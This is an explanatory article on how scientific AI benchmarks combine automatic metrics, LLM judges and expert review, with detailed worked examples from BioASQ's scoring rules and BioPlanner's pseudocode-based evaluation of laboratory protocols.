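# Combining automated scoring and expert review in scientific AI benchmarks

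## Why scientific answers are scored by both programs and experts

A benchmark for an AI system is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because a program only has to compare letters. But many scientific questions call for written answers, such as a paragraph on how a drug affects blood clotting or the steps for extracting DNA from a plant, and two good answers may have hardly a word in common. People trained in the field can tell whether an answer is right, but they are few and their time is expensive, while a single benchmark can collect tens of thousands of answers. In most scientific benchmarks, programs therefore do the bulk of the scoring, and experts write the material the programs rely on, read some of the answers, or both.

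An *output* is the answer a system gives to one benchmark question. A *reference answer* is one that experts wrote or approved, and scoring an output usually means comparing it with the reference answer. An *automated scorer* scores outputs without a person. It can be an *automatic metric*, which is a fixed formula, or an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) prompted to score another system's output. In *expert review*, a person trained in the field reads and judges an output, a question or a reference answer.

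### One question, many correct answers

BioASQ, a yearly challenge in biomedical question answering that began in 2012, includes this question: "What is the mode of inheritance of Wilson's disease (WD)?" Wilson's disease is an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis et al., 2023) gives the reference answer as "WD is an autosomal recessive disorder." Autosomal means that the gene is not on a sex chromosome, and recessive means that one faulty copy is not enough to cause the disease. A geneticist would also accept the answer that WD develops only when both parents pass on a faulty copy of the gene, or that two healthy carriers have a one-in-four chance of having an affected child.

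Experts can list the acceptable wordings of a short answer in advance. When a BioASQ question asks for the name of a gene or a disease, they list the synonyms they know, so that "CaM kinase II" and "CAMK2" both count. But nobody can list every acceptable paragraph. Even experts reach their answers in different ways. When Krithara and colleagues gave pairs of experts the same questions, the two experts in each pair chose largely different papers and passages as evidence but still wrote the same or very similar answers.

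Laboratory protocols, the written step-by-step instructions for an experiment, are even harder to score. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) point out in *BioPlanner* that one technique may take a single line or several paragraphs to describe, and that a small error can change the outcome. *EXACT2*, a paper on the language of biomedical protocols, gives the example of the word "overnight", which means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, so this difference can produce quite different cultures. Experts do not always catch such ambiguities. *Biocoder*, which presents a programming language for biology protocols, describes a plant DNA protocol whose sixth step was to "repeat the extraction". In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, the common reading was to go back to step 4, but the protocol's author had meant step 3.

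Running a protocol is one way to test whether it works, but O'Donoghue and colleagues note that protocols usually cannot be executed automatically, so each test takes a scientist's time at the bench. They ran one model-generated protocol successfully. The result of a run is also hard to interpret. According to *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from the laboratory software company Benchling, scientists get even a published protocol to work only by repeated trial and error, changing it to suit their own instruments and reagents. A run may therefore fail because the protocol is bad or because it doesn't suit the laboratory, and a successful run may depend partly on corrections the scientist made along the way.

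RAND, the American research organisation, names the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as a constraint on evaluating language models at scale. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports 560 submissions to the two phases that ask for answers, each covering a batch of 60 or 80 questions. If every submission included a paragraph for every question in its batch, experts would have between 33,600 and 44,800 paragraphs to read. At two minutes each, reading the lower number would take one person 1,120 hours, or 28 working weeks. Only 21 experts contributed to the BioASQ dataset in its first ten years, and seven of them did most of the work. The 2026 results were still preliminary when they were published because the experts had not finished reading.

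### Automatic metrics

The simplest metrics suit answers that are lists. Take BioASQ's question "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?" (drugs that block a family of signalling enzymes). Let r be the number of names in the reference answer, s the number of names in the output, and c the number that appear in both. Then:

precision = c / s

recall = c / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (s + r)

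Precision falls when the system adds wrong names, and recall falls when it leaves out correct ones. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. If the reference answer has four names and a system returns five, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and F1 is 6/9 = 0.67.

For running text, the usual metrics apply the same arithmetic to words. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the best-known family of them in *ROUGE* (2004) as a way to compare machine summaries with human ones. The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. With a single reference answer:

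ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference answer that also occur in the output) / (all n-grams of the reference answer)

If an n-gram occurs more than once, the formula uses the smaller of its counts in the two texts. The result is recall. Dividing the same matches by the number of n-grams in the output gives precision, and the two combine into an F1 score as before.

The reference answer on Wilson's disease has six words, which form five two-word runs. Below are the scores for two outputs, a correct paraphrase and the reference sentence with "not" inserted.

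| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WD develops only when both parents pass on a faulty copy of the gene. | Yes | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.10 | 0/5 = 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WD is not an autosomal recessive disorder. | No | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.92 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.73 |

The paraphrase shares only the abbreviation "WD" with the reference answer. The false sentence contains every word of the reference answer, and the inserted "not" breaks only one of the reference answer's five pairs of adjacent words. A longer reference answer would not help much. The paraphrase would match a few words like "the" and "of" by chance, and the "not" would lower the false sentence's score even less because it would be one word among a hundred.

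Real outputs show a milder version of the problem. BioASQ warns on the results page for its 2023 question-answering task, *Task 11b*, that "good ROUGE results do not always imply good manual scores". For one round of the 2024 challenge, it published both ROUGE and expert scores for six systems. The system with the highest ROUGE-2 F1 (dmiip5, at 0.290) got lower marks from the experts on all four criteria than the system with the lowest (Fleming-1, at 0.212). On precision, which the experts marked from 1 to 5, dmiip5 got 3.53 and Fleming-1 got 3.97. The system that came second on ROUGE also did well with the experts, so the order was not simply reversed. Six systems, five of which share a name and presumably a team, are too few to estimate how closely the two kinds of score agree.

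Newer metrics, of which BERTScore is the most common, compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves. BERTScore would probably give the paraphrase a higher score, but O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that these metrics may also miss small differences that matter in a protocol, such as the order of two actions or which substance goes into which.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge's prompt needs to include the question, the output, a reference answer or a *rubric*, and a scoring scale that explains what each score means. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a good answer to that question must meet. The model returns a score, often with a short justification. For the Wilson's disease question, the prompt might tell the judge to give 1 if the output describes the same mode of inheritance as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A capable model should then pass the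 paraphrase and fail the sentence with "not" in it, while ROUGE does the reverse.

The wording of a judge's prompt affects its scores. RAND compared five ways of giving a judge a rubric, including presenting it whole and splitting it into separate criteria. The scale matters too. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran 178 real requests from users of a commercial scientific agent through nine models, and three LLM judges scored the resulting 1,602 runs without reference answers. On the ten-point scale, 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. The judges ranked the systems in broadly the same order, although they disagreed about first place. But they disagreed about how many models reached 8, which was zero, one or two depending on the judge. The study had no expert baseline, so it cannot show which judge was closest to what a working scientist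 would accept.

Brueckner and colleagues also summarise earlier research on LLM judges, which found that they track human preferences well across large numbers of general questions. However, the judges favour text that they generated themselves, and the position, length and style of an answer can sway their scores. Human preference is also a weaker standard than scientific correctness, since a reader can prefer a fluent paragraph that gets the inheritance of a disease wrong.

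The two kinds of automated scorer can disagree about the same outputs. In one of BioASQ's 2026 tasks, systems summarised clinical case reports, and the organisers scored the summaries with ROUGE, BERTScore and an LLM judge. Of the two leading teams in English, ixa-sum scored higher on ROUGE-1 (0.44 to 0.38) and slightly higher on BERTScore. The LLM judge scored the other team, NLP4Health, higher on faithfulness to the case (0.76 to 0.73) and completeness (0.94 to 0.83). Without expert scores on the same summaries, there is no way to tell which ranking to trust more.

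### Where experts enter

Experts can contribute before scoring, during it or after it, and the cost grows differently in each case.

Before scoring, experts write or check the questions, reference answers and rubrics. In *LifeSciBench*, a set of life-science research tasks, scientists write each task and its rubric, and other experts review them before any model is tested. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Benchling's benchmark on modifying laboratory protocols, likewise uses real protocols supplied by scientists, who also validated the tasks and rubrics. This work grows with the number of questions but not with the number of models tested. The weakness is that experts have to foresee what a good answer will look like. If a rubric asks for the words "autosomal recessive" and an output gives the one-in-four chance instead, whether it gets credit depends on the automated scorer.

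During scoring, experts read and rate the outputs. This lets them handle unforeseen answers, but it quickly becomes expensive because the amount of reading grows with the number of questions multiplied by the number of systems.

Experts check how far an automated scorer can be trusted by marking a sample of the outputs it has already scored, called the *audit sample*. The benchmark's makers control the cost by choosing the sample size. The audit shows how often the scorer is wrong on the sampled outputs, but it does not correct the scores of outputs the experts never read.

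Both the questions and the scores in a benchmark need checking, because a scorer can misjudge answers to a flawless question or consistently apply a wrong reference answer. *LabCompiler* (2026), which concerns turning imperfect protocols into steps that people and machines can carry out, describes separate expert checks of each. Five reviewers with doctorates and roughly three to five years of laboratory experience checked 20% of the test items in each category of deliberately inserted error. They assessed, among other things, whether the label matched the defect and whether the reference correction restored a coherent protocol. In a separate exercise, experts validated the scores given to model responses.

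The three benchmarks discussed below use experts in different ways. In BioASQ, systems answer biomedical questions. Experts write the questions and reference answers before scoring, then rate every paragraph answer that comes up for manual assessment. BioPlanner converts laboratory protocols into pseudocode (a simplified, program-like notation) so that a program can compare the steps. Before scoring, a laboratory scientist checks the converted protocols line by line. In BioLP-bench, which Ivan Ivanov published in 2024, a model must find the one mistake that would make a protocol fail while ignoring harmless changes. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the benchmark as open-ended and model-graded. People with biological training also took the test to provide a human score for comparison.

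### How one team decided when to call on its experts

Published benchmarks describe the scoring arrangement their makers chose but seldom how they chose it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process from the inside. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, the first author joined a university team of three developers who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, with the university's own teaching consultants as the experts. The study covers only one team at one university, and teaching advice is not laboratory science, but the team faced the same problem of evaluating open-ended answers that only specialists could mark with authority.

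The team first wanted to record real consultations as reference material, but gave up the idea because recording might damage the trust between consultants and lecturers. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little text, and it needed too much cleaning. The team then built a simulated lecturer and paid 18 experts by the hour to advise it in writing, which yielded more than 130 dialogues. The experts found the work repetitive, and one could manage only two or three dialogues in a sitting.

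The developers next wrote criteria for an LLM judge. They drafted a set from online guides to good practice but found it too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts reworded the criteria, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions, and found disagreements. However, they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, and their revisions stayed minor. Some also struggled to remember that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot.

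Then the team asked the experts to rate the chatbot's outputs directly, to compare their ratings with the judge's. Szymanski and colleagues write that this "quickly proved too tedious", because an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with reasons. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that after the workshops they knew roughly how an expert would apply the criteria. They also tried different prompts for the LLM judge until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, although the technical lead remarked that "if I add something else to the prompt, the scores can change".

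So the team used its experts before scoring but not during it, a choice based mainly on what the experts would tolerate. No measurement showed that the developers' ratings matched the experts'. Using developers also weakened the check on the LLM judge, because some of the ratings used to tune the judge came from developers standing in for experts. A developer who has had several sessions with teaching consultants may be a fair substitute for one, but would be much less convincing in place of a cell biologist reading a protocol, where the error may be a missing unit or a wrong incubation time.

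## BioASQ: programs score short answers and experts score paragraphs

BioASQ's main question-answering task asks for up to two answers to each question. The *exact answer* is yes or no, a name, or a list of names. The *ideal answer* is a paragraph of at most 200 words, close to what an expert would write for a colleague. Programs score the exact answers against reference answers, and experts mark the ideal answers. Questions that need an explanation, such as "What is the treatment of infectious mononucleosis?", have only an ideal answer, so their official scores come entirely from experts.

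### From a question to a final score

Krithara and colleagues illustrate the process with the question "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?" CpG islands are stretches of DNA in which the base G follows the base C unusually often. A transcription start site is the point where a cell begins copying a gene into RNA. The question is whether the two tend to occur in the same place.

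The expert who writes a question avoids controversial ones and looks for one that brings up 10 to 60 articles in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. In this case the search terms would include the two in the question and probably a synonym, "transcription initiation site". The search finds articles including "CpG Islands: Starting Blocks for Replication and Transcription". The expert picks enough articles to answer the question and marks every passage in them that answers it fully or in part, even if several passages make the same point. These passages, which BioASQ calls *snippets*, consist of whole sentences and come only from titles and abstracts. If there still isn't enough evidence after further searches, the expert drops the question.

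Next the expert writes the answers. The exact answer is "yes". The ideal answer starts with "Yes" and explains that a CpG island around the start site is related to how the gene is expressed. Both must be based on the snippets, not on the expert's own experience. This lets other people check the reference answers, but the answers can leave out things the expert knows.

Teams run their systems on the questions later, in two 24-hour rounds. According to BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines*, the first batch of 2026 questions came out at 10:00 GMT on Wednesday 18 March. Teams had 24 hours to return up to ten articles and ten snippets per question (Phase A), and could also submit answers based on the evidence their systems had found (Phase A+). On Thursday at 11:00, BioASQ released the articles and snippets its experts had chosen, and teams had another 24 hours to answer the same questions using them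 (Phase B). Three more batches followed at two-week intervals, the last on 29 April.

Programs then give the articles, snippets and exact answers preliminary scores. The experts review the systems' responses and score the ideal answers. They also update the reference material with any correct articles, snippets, names and synonyms they had missed. BioASQ calculates the final scores against this expanded material.

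### The measures for articles and short answers

Nentidis and colleagues list the official measures for 2026, which depend on the type of response:

| Response | Official measure | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Mean average precision (MAP) | Program |
| Snippets | F1 on overlapping characters | Program |
| Yes/no answer | Macro-F1 | Program |
| Single name or number ("factoid") | Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | Program |
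| List of names | Mean F1 | Program |
| Ideal answer | Recall, precision, repetition, readability | Expert |

**Factoid questions.** A system may return up to five guesses, with the one it is most confident about first. For question i, let r(i) be the position of the first correct guess. Then, for n questions:

MRR = (1/r(1) + 1/r(2) + … + 1/r(n)) / n

A question with no correct guess adds 0. Suppose a system answers four questions. Its first guess is right on question 1, its second on question 2 and its third on question 3, and all five guesses are wrong on question 4. Its MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.46. BioASQ also reports strict accuracy, which counts only first guesses (1/4 = 0.25 here), and lenient accuracy, which counts a correct guess in any position (3/4 = 0.75).

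The batches are small, so one question can change a system's score considerably. The last batch of 2026 had 11 factoid questions, each of which could change a system's MRR by up to 1/11, or about 0.09. The best MRR in that batch was 0.576 with the experts' evidence and 0.409 without it, a difference that two questions could account for.

For list questions, the program calculates F1 for each list and averages the scores over the questions. The reference answers include synonyms, but teams may not submit synonyms. If an entry contains several names, the program reads only the first.

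**Yes/no questions.** BioASQ originally planned to use accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and replaced it with macro-F1 in 2018:

macro-F1 = (F1 for "yes" + F1 for "no") / 2

The 2023 results show why accuracy was a poor choice. The first batch that year evidently had 24 yes/no questions, 15 of which had the answer yes. A system that always said yes would have an accuracy of 0.625 but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because its F1 would be 0.77 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In BioASQ's published table for this batch, 13 of the 36 entries have exactly these scores, including two of BioASQ's own baselines.

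Yes/no questions now barely distinguish the best systems. The best macro-F1 in Phase B was a perfect 1.000 in all four batches of 2026. In one batch of 2025, 21 systems answered every yes/no question correctly in Phase B, but only one did in Phase A+, where systems had to find their own evidence (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025*). List questions are harder, with the best F1 in 2026 ranging across batches from 0.361 to 0.654 in Phase B and from 0.234 to 0.484 in Phase A+.

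A snippet returned by a system rarely starts and ends exactly where the expert's does, so the program counts the characters they share. If the expert's snippet has 200 characters and the system returns 300 that include 150 of them, precision is 150/300 = 0.50, recall is 150/200 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.60. BioASQ used MAP for snippets until 2021 and dropped it because several returned snippets can overlap the same reference snippet, which makes MAP hard to interpret.

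**Articles.** Precision and recall ignore the order of a list, but a researcher wants the useful articles at the top. Average precision (AP) takes order into account. Let P(k) be the precision of the first k articles in a system's list. Then:

AP = (sum of P(k) over every position k that holds a relevant article) / D

MAP is the mean of AP over all questions. BioASQ has changed the divisor D twice. *Evaluation Framework Specifications* (Balikas, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) originally specified D as the number of relevant articles in the reference list. In 2015 D became 10, the largest number of articles a system may return, so even a perfect list could not reach an AP of 1 on the many questions with fewer than ten relevant articles. Since 2020, according to BioASQ, D has been the smaller of 10 and the number of relevant articles.

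Here are two invented cases scored under each rule, with lists of ten articles:

| Case | 2013 | 2015–2019 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 relevant articles, found at positions 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25 relevant articles, all ten returned are relevant | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first case the sum is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, and in the second it is 10. The current rule differs from the 2013 rule only when a question has more than ten relevant articles. MAP scores from 2015 to 2019 are not comparable with those from 2020 onwards. Balikas and colleagues planned to rank systems by the geometric mean of AP, which falls sharply when a system fails completely on a few questions, but BioASQ now uses the ordinary mean.

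The best article scores in the four batches of 2026 were 0.283, 0.239, 0.211 and 0.231, which average 0.241. Nentidis and colleagues give the average top score as 0.142, but this is the mean of their column for the average system. With the corrected average, the top score fell by about a quarter from the 0.323 they give for 2025, not by more than half. They suggest that the fall may be related to the many questions from experts new to BioASQ.

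### How experts score a paragraph

The expert who wrote a question also marks the ideal answers to it. BioASQ's assessment tool shows the reference answer at the top of the screen. The expert gives each ideal answer four marks from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"):

- *Recall*: the answer reports all the necessary information.
- *Precision*: the answer contains no irrelevant information.
- *Repetition*: the answer does not repeat the same information, so 5 means no repetition.
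- *Readability*: the answer is fluent and easy to read.

Having the expert who wrote a question mark the answers saves time, because that person knows what the question was meant to find out and has already read the evidence. But a single person's view then decides the marks. Balikas and colleagues planned to have a second expert mark some of the answers to measure agreement.

The four marks can differ widely for the same system. In the first batch of 2023, the system BART averaged 4.32 for readability and 4.76 for repetition but only 2.52 for recall, so its paragraphs read well but left out much of what the experts wanted. UR-IW-3 averaged 4.79 for recall but 3.28 for precision, so its paragraphs covered most of what the experts wanted but also included material they didn't want.

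None of the four criteria directly measures whether an answer is true. An expert would presumably take marks off a false statement under recall or precision, but the definitions do not specify which. For example, "WD is not an autosomal recessive disorder" is a false answer to the question about Wilson's disease. An expert could reasonably give it 1 for recall and 1 for precision, but it could still get 5 for both readability and repetition because it is fluent and repeats nothing. Its average would then be 3, the middle of the scale. Anyone using BioASQ's scores to judge correctness should therefore look at recall and precision separately from readability and repetition.

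The averages also mix the quality of a system's answers with how often it answered. Under the 2026 guidelines, a submission that is not an answer, such as an empty string or the words "no answer", gets 0 on all four criteria, below the scale's minimum of 1. A system that scores 4.5 on 80% of the questions and submits non-answers for the rest averages 3.6, the same as a system that scores 3.6 on every question. Some systems in the 2023 tables average less than 1, so their marks must include zeros.

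Other entries in those tables have dashes instead of expert marks, including 11 of the 36 in the first batch of 2023. BioASQ explains on its page for Phase A of the same challenge that a dash means the system did not submit that kind of response. This probably applies to the ideal answers too, because the 11 rows have no ROUGE scores either. It does not explain Fleming-4's missing ROUGE scores, because that system has expert marks of about 1 on every criterion.

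The top systems receive similar marks. Krithara and colleagues report that the best systems average more than 4 out of 5, and remark that experts seem satisfied with imperfect answers as long as the information is there. In the second batch of 2023, IISR-2 averaged 4.87, 4.63, 4.80 and 4.95 on the four criteria, which left little room on the scale for a better system to score higher.

### Why the first scores are provisional

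In BioASQ's early years, experts tried to find every article relevant to their questions. Krithara and colleagues call this unrealistic, and since 2016 experts have needed to find only enough articles to answer with confidence. The reference lists are therefore short when programs first score the systems, averaging 2.9 articles per question in the 2025 test. A system may return up to ten articles, and one that returned ten would have a precision of only about 0.29 even if it found every article on the reference list.

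The experts then read what the systems found and add the relevant articles to the reference list. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 9.33 articles per question across BioASQ's 5,729 questions, calculated before the experts had finished reviewing that year's test questions. The 2026 overview gives an average of 10.74 for the same questions, a difference of about 8,100 articles. If all of them belong to the 340 test questions of 2025, the average for those questions rose from 2.9 to about 27. BioASQ does not publish this figure, and the estimate is too high if experts also added articles to older questions. But it suggests that the reference list used in the first round of scoring in 2025 contained only about one in ten of the articles that the experts eventually accepted.

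A small example shows how this can affect a system's score. Suppose the reference list for a question contains articles A, B and C. System 1 returns X, A, Y, Z and B, in that order. X and Y are relevant, but the expert missed them. System 2 returns only A, B and C.

| | AP before the expert adds X and Y | AP afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | (1/2 + 2/5) / 3 = 0.30 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5) / 5 = 0.76 |
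| System 2 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.00 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.60 |

System 1 more than doubles its score and overtakes System 2. Preliminary scores are too low for systems that find good articles outside the reference list, and they can be too high for systems that find only articles the expert already had.

Missing synonyms have a similar effect on short answers. One BioASQ example question asks which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis. If the reference answer lists only "Epstein–Barr virus", a system that answers "human herpesvirus 4", another name for the same virus, gets 0. Once an expert adds the synonym, the same answer gets 1.

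These corrections miss any relevant article that neither the expert nor a participating system found. A system tested later on the same questions would get no credit for finding such an article. This weakness is common to all benchmarks that use pooling, in which experts inspect only the items that participating systems ranked highest.

BioASQ publishes the program that scores articles and exact answers, which needs only a file of reference material and a file of system responses. Anyone can rerun it after the experts revise the reference material, or use it to score a model released years later. The expert marks for ideal answers cannot be reproduced this way. The experts who wrote the questions would have to return to compare a new model's paragraphs with those of the 2023 systems on equal terms.

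Final scores take months. The 2025 task ran from March to May, but the overview for the September conference had only preliminary scores because the assessment was "still in progress". The 2026 overview also has no expert marks for the main task. Readers of these overviews can provisionally compare how well systems find articles and name genes, but cannot yet tell which system writes the best paragraphs.

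### How much the experts read

BioASQ's original plan limited the experts' reading in two ways. For articles and snippets, experts would inspect only the top k items in each system's list, and the organisers would choose k once they knew how many systems had entered. For ideal answers, experts would mark a sample of m questions. Balikas and colleagues did not fix m, but they did set rules for choosing the questions:

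1. The organisers sort the questions into easy, difficult and very difficult, according to how well the systems did on them in Phase A.
2. They draw about the same number of questions from each group.
3. They also draw about the same number from each expert, because experts mark the answers to their own questions and the workload should be even.

For example, with five experts, a sample of 30 questions would contain ten of each difficulty and six from each expert.

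This design ensures that the sample includes hard questions, but a plain average over the sample would differ from the average over the full test. Suppose half the questions are easy, 30% are difficult and 20% are very difficult, and a system averages 4.5, 4.0 and 3.0 on the three groups. It would average 4.05 over the full test but 3.83 over the sample. The organisers could correct for this by weighting the groups. Since every system faces the same sampled questions, the effect on the ranking would be smaller than the effect on the scores.

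In the plan, experts inspect the "top m" ideal answers of each system, which probably means its answers to the m sampled questions. Systems were supposed to list their answers in order of confidence, so read literally, the phrase would have experts read only the answers each system ranked highest, and therefore different questions for different systems. But Balikas and colleagues also write that the confidence order would not affect the manual evaluation.

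The plan also included the option of using ideal answers that got at least 3 from the experts on every criterion as extra reference answers for ROUGE. This would have helped answers with different good wordings score well.

Recent descriptions no longer mention a sample. Nentidis and colleagues write of the 2025 tasks that the expert team "assesses each ideal answer in the responses". The 2026 guidelines say that experts will examine the articles, snippets and answers that the systems return, but don't specify what share of them. BioASQ may have stopped sampling, or "each" may loosely mean each answer that the experts get to.

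BioASQ's 560 submissions in 2026 (241 in Phase A+ and 319 in Phase B) could contain at most 39,200 paragraphs, calculated from BioASQ's counts at an average of 70 questions per batch. An expert could have to score up to about 140 paragraphs for a single question, giving each one four marks. At two minutes per paragraph, that would take more than four and a half hours.

The true number is probably lower, because teams may submit exact answers without ideal ones. In the first batch of 2023, experts marked 25 of the 36 entries. The same share in 2026 would reduce the total to about 27,000 paragraphs, or 900 hours at two minutes each. Split among ten experts, that would be about 90 hours apiece. So they might read everything, and this workload would help explain why the final scores take months.

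Some systems probably submitted identical paragraphs. In the second batch of 2023, the systems capstone-1, capstone-2 and capstone-3 have the same four ROUGE scores to four decimal places and the same expert marks. MQ-4 has the same ROUGE scores, but its marks differ by 0.01 or 0.02 on two criteria. If the texts were the same, at least some experts marked the same paragraph more than once and gave it slightly different marks.

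The number of questions has fallen while the number of systems has grown. The table below shows the maximum number of paragraphs experts could have received in each of three editions, assuming every system answered every question. The 2020 figures come from *Overview of BioASQ 8a and 8b* (Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues, 2020).

| Year | Test questions | Systems that gave answers | Maximum number of paragraphs |
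|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 500 | 72 | 36,000 |
| 2025 | 340 | 79 in Phase A+, 88 in Phase B | 56,780 |
| 2026 | 280 | 81 in Phase A+, 112 in Phase B | 54,040 |

These maximums are all too high, since few systems enter every batch (the submission counts for 2026 give 39,200, not 54,040), but they can be compared with each other. BioASQ asked 44% fewer questions in 2026 than in 2020, yet the maximum amount experts might have to read grew by half. Much of the increase comes from Phase A+, added in 2024, in which the experts mark a second set of answers to the same questions.

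### Synergy: questions without a reference answer

BioASQ runs a second question-answering task, Synergy, for topics on which the evidence is still developing. It began in the 2021 edition with questions about COVID-19. Experts in Synergy ask questions without knowing whether anyone can answer them yet, whereas in the main task an expert has to find the answer before the systems see the question.

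In each of the task's four rounds, systems search the current version of PubMed and return articles and snippets, and experts judge which are relevant. An expert marks a question as ready to answer once they decide the evidence is sufficient. Systems then also submit exact and ideal answers, which the experts assess. The systems receive the experts' judgements before the next round and can use them to improve. An expert closes a question after getting a fully satisfactory answer that is unlikely to change, or after losing interest in it.

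Systems get no credit for returning an article that the experts judged in an earlier round. Later rounds tend to be harder because the most obvious articles no longer count. In 2026 the best MAP was 0.538 in the first round and between 0.249 and 0.337 in the other three.

Experts contributed 63 new questions in 2026, on subjects such as Cushing syndrome and the response to cancer treatment, and the second round also included three older questions. By the end, the systems had found enough evidence to answer 64 of the 66 questions, including all three older ones. For 48 of the 66, or 73%, at least one system wrote a paragraph that the expert considered as good as a reference answer. In 2025, this happened for 35 of 74 questions, or about 47%.

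The increase from 47% to 73% is not good evidence that the systems improved, because the questions were different. Of the 74 questions in 2025, 27 were still open from earlier editions, and these may well be harder to settle than new ones.

Synergy also requires much less reading from experts than the main task. Teams submitted 79 sets of responses in 2026, or about 20 per round. The three rounds with answers had 42, 55 and 47 questions ready, so the experts had at most about 2,800 paragraphs to read if the submissions were spread evenly. The articles and paragraphs they accept also become reference material for questions that had none.

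A drawback of Synergy is that its experts lack an independent point of comparison. In the main task, experts search the literature and write an answer before seeing any system output, so they should notice when a fluent paragraph leaves out an important finding. Synergy experts judge paragraphs against evidence that the systems supplied. If every system misses the same important article, an expert may accept a paragraph that a separate search would have shown to be incomplete.

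## BioPlanner: scoring laboratory protocols as pseudocode

Laboratory protocols are harder to score than the paragraphs that BioASQ leaves to experts, but BioPlanner, which O'Donoghue and colleagues presented at a language-processing conference in December 2023, tries to score them almost without experts. A language model first rewrites a published protocol as pseudocode, using a short list of functions such as "mix" or "incubate" that it defines for that protocol. The tested model then gets the protocol's title, a short description and the list of functions, and has to write the pseudocode itself. A program can compare the two versions because they use the same functions. In effect, the tested model answers a series of multiple-choice questions about which function comes next.

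### From a protocol to a score

Take an invented protocol for growing baker's yeast and measuring how dense the culture is:

1. Put 5 mL of broth in a sterile tube.
2. Add one yeast colony.
3. Shake at 200 rpm overnight at 30 °C.
4. Mix the tube, because yeast settles.
5. Put 1 mL of the culture in a cuvette (a small clear container that fits a light meter).
6. Measure the density at 600 nm.

The converting model might define five functions, with their arguments (the details each one needs) in brackets:

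```
add_liquid(container, liquid, volume)
inoculate(container, source)
incubate(container, temperature, time, shaking)
mix(container)
measure_density(container, wavelength)
```

It then writes the reference pseudocode:

```
add_liquid(container="tube", liquid="broth", volume="5 mL")
inoculate(container="tube", source="yeast colony")
incubate(container="tube", temperature="30 °C", time="overnight", shaking="200 rpm")
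mix(container="tube")
add_liquid(container="cuvette", liquid="culture", volume="1 mL")
measure_density(container="cuvette", wavelength="600 nm")
```

Suppose the tested model, which has seen the functions but not the six steps, returns this:

```
add_liquid(container="tube", liquid="broth", volume="5 mL")
inoculate(container="tube", source="yeast colony")
mix(container="tube")
incubate(container="tube", temperature="60 °C", time="16 hours")
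measure_density(container="tube", wavelength="600 nm")
```

BioPlanner scores the choice of functions by precision and recall, calculated as for BioASQ's lists except that repeated calls count separately. Each of the five calls in the output matches a different call in the reference, so precision is 5/5 = 1.00. The reference has six calls, and the output lacks the second "add_liquid", so recall is 5/6 = 0.83.

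For the order of the functions, the program uses the Levenshtein distance, L_d. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. It was designed for the letters of a word, and here each function call counts as one letter. BioPlanner divides it by N, the number of calls in the reference:

L_dn = L_d / N

In the example, inserting "incubate" before "mix" and changing the later "incubate" to "add_liquid" is enough to produce the reference sequence. That is two edits, so L_dn = 2/6 = 0.33. A perfect output scores 0. An empty output scores 1 because all N calls must be inserted. A long, wrong output can score above 1.

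BioPlanner scores arguments only where the function is right, so as not to penalise the same mistake twice. It first computes precision and recall for the argument names. The five matched calls have 12 arguments in the reference. The output gives 11 of them and leaves out "shaking", so precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.92. Then it compares the values in two ways. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts shared runs of words. SciBERTscore uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each value into a vector E, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs:

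SciBERTscore = (1/N) × sum of cos(E(output value), E(reference value))

O'Donoghue and colleagues set two other tasks. In next-step prediction, the model is given part of the reference pseudocode and must write the next call. Accuracy is the share of steps for which it picks the right function. In function retrieval, the model must pick a protocol's functions from a list that also includes functions from other protocols.

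### How people checked the reference pseudocode

The BioProt dataset comes from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods. The site had more than 9,000 public protocols at the time. A program removed protocols that had no description, had fewer than three steps, or contained tables or any images or linked files that it could not process. People then removed those that had nothing to do with biology or were too badly written to follow. The final set has 100 protocols, averaging 12.5 steps, 10.3 functions and 17.2 lines of pseudocode.

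GPT-4 converted the protocols to pseudocode, with one worked example in its prompt. An automatic check sent the code back if it was not valid Python, defined no functions, or contained a function without arguments or a number without a unit. GPT-4 then reviewed its own work for errors and omissions.

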